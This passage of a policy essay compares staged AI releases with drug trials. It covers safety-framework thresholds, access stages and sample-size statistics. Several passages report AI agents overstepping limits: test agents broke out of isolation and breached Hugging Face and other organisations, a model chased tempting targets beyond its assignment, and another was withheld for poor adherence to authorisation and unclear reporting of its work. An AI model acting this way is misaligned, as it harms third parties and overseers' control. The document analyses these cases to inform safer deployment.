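Doctors who run trials face a similar problem, because one group of their patients may get the worse treatment. The usual justification is equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise depends on disagreement in the expert community, even if an individual doctor prefers one treatment. As long as informed experts disagree, no patient in the trial gets a treatment known to be inferior.

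Some software experiments meet the condition of equipoise. If designers honestly disagree about which of two page layouts is clearer, an A/B test wrongs neither group. But a company usually releases an update because it already thinks the update is better, or at least will sell better. There may also be no community of experts to disagree about the update, since outsiders have not seen it or its test results. The company also intends to give everyone the update unless something goes wrong, whereas a trial in equipoise could just as well end with everyone keeping the old treatment.

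In the example, the developer suspects that its update raises distress, so on that outcome the evidence already favours the old version. Equipoise would require some benefit that informed people think might outweigh the extra distress. Better medical advice could qualify, but slightly faster replies would not.

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that equipoise is the wrong test even in medicine, because it gives researchers the duties of a treating doctor. On their view, researchers mainly owe participants a study that does not exploit them. This standard fits a software company better, since the company is not its users' doctor. It would still rule out exposing people to a suspected harm without telling them when the company gets most of the benefit.

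### The thresholds that developers have written

AI developers have already written precautionary thresholds, mostly for catastrophes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. The table compares three of the policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025); *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

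| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe harm through biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself | Catastrophe through chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems or automated research | Severe harm in several areas, including harmful manipulation |
| Evidence | Capability tests and expert judgement | Whatever supports a "strong argument", with no fixed list of tests | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment of risk |
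| Burden of proof | On OpenAI in recent cases, where it acted because it could not rule the danger out | On the developer, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry | On Google DeepMind, which judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| What follows | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Planned safeguards and public risk reports; a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Protections, some of them before a model reaches the threshold |

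OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to such harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. The Decoder reported that an internal advisory group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, but management decides.

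Anthropic's thresholds are more specific about whom a model could help or replace. One concerns models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such a catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. This applies strong precaution only to catastrophic harm, much as Sunstein and Gardiner proposed. But Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommendations if its competitors ignore them, and its own separate plans are mostly less demanding.

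Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added a second kind, tracked capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly only after an internal body approves a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomed the new levels but criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

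A medical researcher would find the treatment of evidence the strangest part of these release conditions. A trial protocol fixes the measurements beforehand so that nobody can look at the data and then choose the test that gives the answer they hoped for. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its reason was that its most accurate tests changed too often to be written into the policy. That is a fair reason not to fix the tests for years, but a company could still fix them for one model a few weeks before testing starts.

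### Showing a danger and failing to rule it out

A test can show that a model is dangerous if the model does the dangerous thing. Showing that a model is not dangerous is much harder, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly or tried too few approaches. Some models fall in between, performing well enough to worry their developers but not clearly crossing a threshold.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can carry out tasks on the web, as High capability in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

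Anthropic (2026) later described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it cannot argue that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about a pathogen differs from growing one. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

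The same uncertainty can be brief. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

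The evidence was more direct for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released to a few vetted customers in November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

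The delay calculation helps explain why a developer should act before it has proof like this. If the harm were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability for the six-week stage would fall from 1.2% to 0.0012%, or about one in 80,000. No existing test can show that a model's risk is that low. A company that waits for proof of danger therefore accepts a much larger risk than the calculation allows.

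Acting on doubt also gives developers a reason to test well, because safeguards apply until the company can rule the danger out. If only proven danger triggered safeguards, a company that tested carelessly would seldom find any and so would seldom have to apply them. However, acting on doubt means that some harmless models will be delayed or restricted unnecessarily. Taken to the extreme, it would restrict every model forever, since nobody can rule out every danger. A usable threshold therefore has to specify how much doubt is acceptable.

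Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to set these conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. The July 2026 version is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seem likely to accelerate further. At double speed, one year brings two years' progress, so if computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

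Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

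On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not name the future models or give the expected acceleration in the filing, so outsiders cannot check the forecast. It was also unclear what would follow, because Anthropic was still evaluating the implications.

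### Slow harm to many users

Most of these thresholds concern what a few people could do with a model. One person with a biological weapon could kill thousands, so a developer can look for the danger before release by testing what experts can do with the model. The update, by contrast, gives no user a new ability, so it would cross none of the capability thresholds, however many extra cases of distress it caused.

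Persuasion is the closest the frameworks have come to this kind of harm. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The 2025 version removed the persuasion category (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle them through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion may partly need a response from society as a whole, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

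In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation. AI News reported that it covers models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. A model that crossed this level might well affect millions of people. But an assistant without such a strong ability to manipulate could still make its users slightly lonelier or more anxious.

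The companies have a reasonable case for keeping the frameworks narrow. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the worst risks and leaves others to its usage rules and its research on social effects. A framework that covered every harm might also give less attention to the catastrophic ones. But if the narrow framework is the only one with written thresholds, slow harms have no agreed point at which a release must wait. A threshold for slow harms would have to be based on outcomes, such as the share of users in distress, rather than on the system's abilities. The developer can measure outcomes only after some people have the system, and effects that appear only when most people use it would be measured too late to delay its release.

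### Thresholds that their authors can change

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The most disputed change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Until then, as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states, the policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy required certain protections at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. The new policy dropped that general commitment.

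Anthropic's main stated reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also cited ambiguous test results, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger, and a political climate hostile to regulation. One company might be unable to provide some protections alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, quoted in Firstpost, that mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

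The argument about competitors has some force in the delay calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will cause the same harm during the six weeks anyway. The stage then saves only 2 instead of 10, while the delay still loses 6. But every company can reason this way about the others, and if they all do, nobody waits. A pledge that lapses under competition is also weakest when companies are most tempted to cut corners. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer gave any weight to AI companies' safety promises.

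Anthropic kept some duties to delay. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay as needed until its protections at least match theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but is not required to pause. The first case will probably be rare, because several leading companies are close together.

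In a drug trial, researchers can also change their protocol, but they generally need the ethics committee's approval first. Anthropic's own board must approve changes to the company's policy, and it must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, so outsiders can at least see which commitments it has dropped.

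OpenAI's framework is also open to revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its first warning about Astra and before it classified the model as Critical. OpenAI's practice became stricter, although rewriting the rules as a model approaches the limit invites suspicion. By November, a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from research to use by employees and another before it reached customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it acknowledged that the new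 requirements slowed its releases.

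## Choosing who gets access first and when access widens

Once a system meets the conditions for release, its developer has to decide who will use it first. Engineers who worry about reliability pick accounts at random. AI developers now tend to release their most capable models first to organisations they trust. This makes misuse less likely, but developers learn little about how the models will affect the public.

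### The ladder of access

Most releases climb at least part of the same ladder.

| Stage | Who can use the system | What the developer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and automated tests | Faults in everyday work, and what the model can do under test |
| Invited testers | Outside experts | Ways to misuse or break the system |
| Trusted access | Users whom the developer or a government has vetted | Whether specialists benefit from the riskiest abilities |
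| Limited preview | A small group of customers | Whether the product works in real jobs |
| Percentage of the public | A random selection of accounts | What the system does to ordinary users |
| General availability | Anyone, or anyone who pays | Rare harms and the effects of mass use |
| Published weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Very little, since the developer no longer sees how people use the model |

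Developers skip stages, merge them or run two at once. A limited preview can be as small as a trusted access stage, but the developer may choose its members for other reasons, such as how much they pay or how much computing power is available. The developer can withdraw the system at every stage except the last. Companies that make their money by selling access usually stop at general availability.

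### What counts as a dose

Phase 1 drug trials also proceed in steps, but researchers raise the dose rather than the size of the audience. In the traditional design for cancer drugs, known as 3+3, three patients receive a low dose. If none of them has a severe side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has a severe side effect. If two patients have severe side effects at the same dose, the researchers stop raising it.

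This limits how many people a bad dose can hurt, but passing a step is only weak evidence that the dose is safe. Suppose a dose causes severe side effects in 30% of patients. There is a 34% chance that none of the first three patients has them, and a 15% chance that one of the first three does but none of the next three do. The researchers would therefore move on to a higher dose about half the time.

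Drug researchers have learned to wait between volunteers. In London in 2006, doctors gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, a few minutes apart, at a dose far below the one that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six became critically ill. European guidance now recommends giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before giving it to anyone else.

The dose of an AI system is closer to what the system can do in the hands of one person than to the number of users. The number of users goes up during a staged release, but a pill does not get stronger when more people take it. The dose has at least three parts: the abilities the developer has switched on, the permissions the system has (to read files, send messages or spend money), and the time it acts without anyone checking.

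If an agent makes one damaging mistake in every 10,000 hours of unsupervised work, it will make about one a day when 100,000 people each let it run for six minutes a day, and 12 a day when 5,000 people let it run around the clock. A developer that counted only users would think the second release was 20 times more cautious. OpenAI treated the number of users separately from the amount of unsupervised work when it opened its dots agents to many more subscribers but still required American users to confirm every payment.

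Widening access to an AI system differs from raising the dose of a drug when a new permission creates a new kind of harm. Researchers can usually expect a higher dose to do more of what a lower dose did, so they can treat mild side effects as a warning of worse ones. An assistant that can only draft emails cannot send one to the wrong person, so its developer learns nothing about that risk from a year of flawless drafting. A developer should therefore add users, abilities and permissions separately. If it adds them all in the same week, it will struggle to work out which caused a new harm.

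### Choosing by trust or by chance

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI began an invitation-only programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and gave its members models that were more capable at security work or less likely to refuse it. Vetting is useful because the same skill helps a defender repair a flaw and an attacker exploit it. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious cyberattack if the model could help. A random 1% of 500 million users would include about 50 such people and very few of the engineers who protect power grids. A vetted group should include many of those engineers and, if the vetting works, no attackers.

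For ordinary harms, however, results from a vetted group can be badly misleading. Suppose the update that may cause distress does so only through long personal conversations. One in 20 users has such conversations, and distress rises by three cases per 10,000 users overall. The developer first gives the update to a million employees of vetted organisations, of whom only one in 200 has them. Distress among these employees would rise by only a tenth as much, 0.3 per 10,000, or about 30 extra cases instead of 300. If the developer's limit were a rise of one per 10,000, the update would pass and then cause 150,000 extra cases a week among the public.

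Adding more vetted organisations would not correct this error, because their employees would differ from the public in the same way. Choosing a million people at random would avoid it, but the developer would still need enough users and time to tell the extra cases from normal variation.

A developer can combine the two methods by reserving the dangerous abilities for people it has vetted and giving everything else to a random sample of the public. In the best-known releases of 2026, developers reserved the dangerous abilities in this way but then released to paying customers, who are not a random sample of the public. Children and people on low incomes, for example, are probably less common among subscribers than among free users.

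### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Staged release of AI systems began with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam, so it published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Over those nine months, OpenAI watched for misuse and shared larger versions with university researchers, who studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. It released the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

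Each stage of GPT-2's release introduced a more capable model rather than admitting more users, much like raising the dose in a drug trial. Because OpenAI published the weights each time, it could stop further releases but could not undo earlier ones.

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who could use it. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations, because of the model's skill at hacking. Axios called Anthropic the first AI company to do this with a new model, although OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with selected partners. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the other launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head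 start, and reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. It also promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In June, it released two versions of a successor, Mythos 5 for a small vetted group and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a later version, confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The trusted and public stages therefore differed in the abilities that users could reach. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for the restricted abilities, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

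### OpenAI and Google from June to November 2026

On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). ABC News reported that there were roughly 20 partners (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved them one by one, which went further than the voluntary review President Trump had set up by executive order earlier that month.

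OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. A trusted stage suits the second question well because security professionals are the people a filter against hacking is most likely to block by mistake. But OpenAI objected to government approval as a long-term arrangement because it kept the best tools from users who needed them. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to the general public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release.

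OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra on its own initiative. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, it also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It then trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other safeguards, including filters on the model's output and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

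On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only a few testers who protect critical infrastructure received its full hacking abilities, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Astra therefore had two release schedules, a fast one for most of its abilities and a much slower one for the most dangerous.

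OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Bloomberg (2026) reported that in late September OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done. This is the clearest example from this period of a stage gate working, because OpenAI found the fault before the model left the company and cancelled a planned release over it.

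Google released Gemini 4 Argon much as OpenAI had released Sol. On 30 September it announced the model and gave it to members of Fairwind, which Fortune (2026) described as a programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. Fairwind vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google planned to widen access only after testing with US agencies and trusted partners. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Consumers needed a subscription, and Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*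 noted that free users were still waiting.

OpenAI kept GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised hacking model, at the trusted stage. On 5 November it gave the model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work such as breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses. It opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers the same day, and NDTV reported that it planned to give them the new model over the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers had already used the new model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had begun to fix. They had also reported 304 critical findings to Linux maintainers, with proposed repairs. Once these flaws are fixed, attackers who later get a similar model can no longer use them.

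OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a more capable model, to subscribers without the separate organisations-first stage that GPT-6 Astra had gone through. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and developers all got access on 17 November. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. It was also the company's first public model with a High rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had already built and tested safeguards for this class of model, but it was relying on its experience with an earlier version, and GPT-6.1 Astra had just shown that a new version can behave worse.

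### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more powerful systems and learning from each. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the case for it in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). No laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a system, so some problems will appear only in use. Institutions also adapt to what they have encountered, and legislators will not write good rules for a technology they have never tried. If developers worked in secret until they had something very powerful, everyone would have to adapt at once, whereas gradual releases should make each surprise smaller.

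GPT-2 supports the claim that developers can fail to foresee how a model will be misused. OpenAI warned of fake news, impersonation and spam in its first announcement. It did not mention students handing in machine-written homework, which became one of the first problems schools had with ChatGPT.

The argument is weaker as a defence of how fast OpenAI releases models. Institutions need time to adapt as well as contact with the models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A school that rewrote its exams in September to suit one model would have faced the next before the end of the term. Each release also earns money for the next model and pushes competitors to release their own. Frequent small releases can therefore bring powerful systems sooner and leave society less time to adapt overall.

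Who learns from a release also matters. The records of what users asked and what went wrong belong to the company. Teachers, doctors and regulators see only the effects they encounter themselves unless the company publishes more. Some harms are also too severe to learn about by letting them happen. Teachers can change how they set homework after a wave of machine-written essays, but nobody should plan to learn about biological weapons by waiting for an attack.

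Altman's critics need to offer an alternative, and keeping systems inside the laboratory has its own dangers. The developer would have a powerful tool that nobody else could examine, and the eventual release would be a larger shock. On balance, the case for iterative deployment is good where harms appear early, the developer can reverse them, and each stage lasts long enough for someone to notice them.

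### Short stages and changed versions

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each spent 13 days in a limited stage. That is long enough for a developer to learn whether its filters block legitimate work and whether experts can break them, but too short to learn whether people become dependent on the system over several months. If an update caused distress only after four weeks of use, a 13-day stage would find no cases, however many people took part.

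The time between stages can also be too short for outsiders to read the evidence. On 9 September, six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI revised the section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on alignment (whether the model does what its users and developers intend). It explained more fully how it had tested the model, and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The correction was proper and candid, but a customer who had relied on the first edition might already have been using the model for days.

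Testers may not have had the same version that the public later got. People with early access to GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, their complaints may have been out of date, as was any reassurance from their tests. A drug company that changed its formula after phase 3 would have to show that the new pill worked like the old one. A software developer could follow a simpler rule and restart the current stage whenever it changes the model substantially.

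### Rivals, open models and restricted defenders

A developer controls access only to its own model. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of about the same size, built with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. After that, OpenAI could still learn from the final stage of its release, but it could no longer keep such a model from anyone determined to get one.

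The same problem limits the head start that trusted access gives to defenders. Suppose defenders with a new model repair a quarter of the remaining serious flaws each month. They would repair about 82% of the flaws in six months but only 12% in 13 days. OpenAI and Anthropic extend the head start by keeping the most dangerous abilities restricted after they release the rest of the model. But if a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model after two months, the head start ends with 44% of the flaws repaired, whatever the original developer does.

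Restrictions can also leave defenders worse off. In June Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after their release, to comply with a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, criticised the order. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable and found no risk in the model that was absent from other public models, including Chinese ones, ABC News reported. If he was right, the shutdown took a tool away from security teams that had relied on Fable but did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model.

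Safeguards cause a milder form of the same problem. Some security companies had complained that earlier GPT models refused legitimate requests, and in April OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive model. Any vetting scheme picks winners, although Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Apple and JPMorganChase are easy to vet and would have good security anyway. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the help more, and may not know where to apply. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder defenders more than it ultimately intended, and planned to admit more defenders over time.

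### Tests that reach outsiders

Staged release is based on the idea that the early stages are safe, but testing has led to security breaches. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the outside world. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

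No member of the public used the agents in the Hugging Face test, so the dose measured by number of users was zero. It was very high by the other measures, because the agents had strong hacking abilities and worked for long periods without supervision. They may also have had weaker protections than a paying customer's agent. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Testers often turn such safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them, so the first stage of a release can be the most dangerous one for third parties.

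Phase 1 trials are a poor guide here because their volunteers have been told the risks and agreed to them, which Hugging Face had not. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses are a better comparison, because their staff must show that the containment works before the virus arrives. A developer could apply the same rule to an agent with hacking skills. Before the test, someone outside the team would try to get out of the test environment, and the developer would know whom to warn if an agent escaped. During the test, a monitor would be able to stop every agent at once.

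OpenAI first responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, strengthening the isolation of its systems and training Astra to respect limits. It then built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack, and added tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known attack, and a different task might include a temptation nobody has thought of.

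According to Bloomberg, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after further incidents and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This is safer than relying on the models to behave well, because it can protect outsiders even from a model that ignores its instructions. But the developer also learns less at this stage. Many customers will want an agent that can use the internet, and if the developer has tested it only offline, those customers will be among the first to find out how it behaves online.

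## Working out how many users and how many weeks a stage needs

After choosing who gets an update first, a developer has to decide how many users to admit and how long to wait before admitting more. A stage that is too small or too short will look safe even if the update is harmful, while one that is larger than necessary exposes extra people to possible harm. Statisticians can calculate the number of users fairly exactly, but the number of weeks depends on how quickly the harm develops, which is often unknown.

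### When no case has appeared

Suppose a stage ends and no user has suffered a particular harm. Let *p* be the chance that the system harms any one user and *n* the number of users. If one user's harm does not affect another's, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer can then ask how high *p* could be before a clean result would be surprising, taking "surprising" to mean a chance of only 5%:

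(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications. A surgeon with no complications in 300 operations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1 in 100.

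| Rate of harm to rule out | Users needed, with no case among them | Share of 500 million users | People harmed at that rate if all 500 million had the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0006% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.06% | 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.6% | 500 |

A phase 3 trial that gave a drug to 3,000 people would therefore be large enough for only the first row. If the system harms even one user out of 3 million, the upper limit rises from 3 in 3 million to about 4.7 in 3 million.

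The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. When no trial participant had a particular side effect, drug-safety specialists also use the rule to state how common it could be. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

The rule works only if the developer notices every case and knows that the system caused it. This is realistic when an agent deletes its user's files, but not when a user is in distress, because 0.15% of the users in the running example are in acute distress every week anyway.

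### Comparing two versions

For a harm that also happens without the update, the developer has to compare two randomly chosen groups, one on each version. The number of users needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the rate of distress on the old version and *p*₂ the rate on the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms. If the two versions are equally safe, there is a 5% chance that the result will suggest a difference in one direction or the other. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. With rates of 0.15% and 0.18%, the formula gives about 287,000 users in each group.

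In numbers of people, about 431 out of 287,000 users would be in distress in a week on the old version and 517 on the new one, a difference of 86. Chance would typically move that difference up or down by about 31, the square root of 431 + 517. The developer would treat a difference as real only if it were more than 1.96 times that, or about 60. When the expected difference is 86, the observed difference will be above 60 in about four trials out of five.

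The developer would miss the harm in one trial in five. Raising the power to 90% takes about 385,000 users per group, which is a small burden for a large developer.

The test itself would harm people, since the update would put these 86 in distress. The 1% release would do the same to 1,500 people a week, and full release to 150,000. The 1% release gives the update to 5 million users, about 17 times as many as this comparison needs. The developer could expose even fewer people by measuring distress in more users of the old version. If it measured 5 million of them, it would need to give the update to only about 161,000 people, and the update would harm 48 of them in a week.

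Detecting a smaller difference takes far more users, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the limit is a rise of one case per 10,000 users, the developer needs about 2.4 million users per group to detect that rise. It needs about as many if it must instead prove that a harmless update stays under the limit. All these figures assume that the developer checks the results once, at the end, because repeated checks produce more false alarms. They also assume that the version one user receives does not affect other users, and if it does, a larger sample will not fix the problem.

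### A rare harm from a vaccine

Vaccine researchers learned about sample size from RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. A few infants vaccinated in early trials developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts that the trials were not designed to assess this risk and that the results were not statistically significant. The FDA approved RotaShield on 31 August 1998, and the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

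By July 1999 the US reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, and officials suspended use of the vaccine. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports 101 confirmed cases by 15 October, when the manufacturer, Wyeth-Lederle, withdrew the vaccine. It had caused about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

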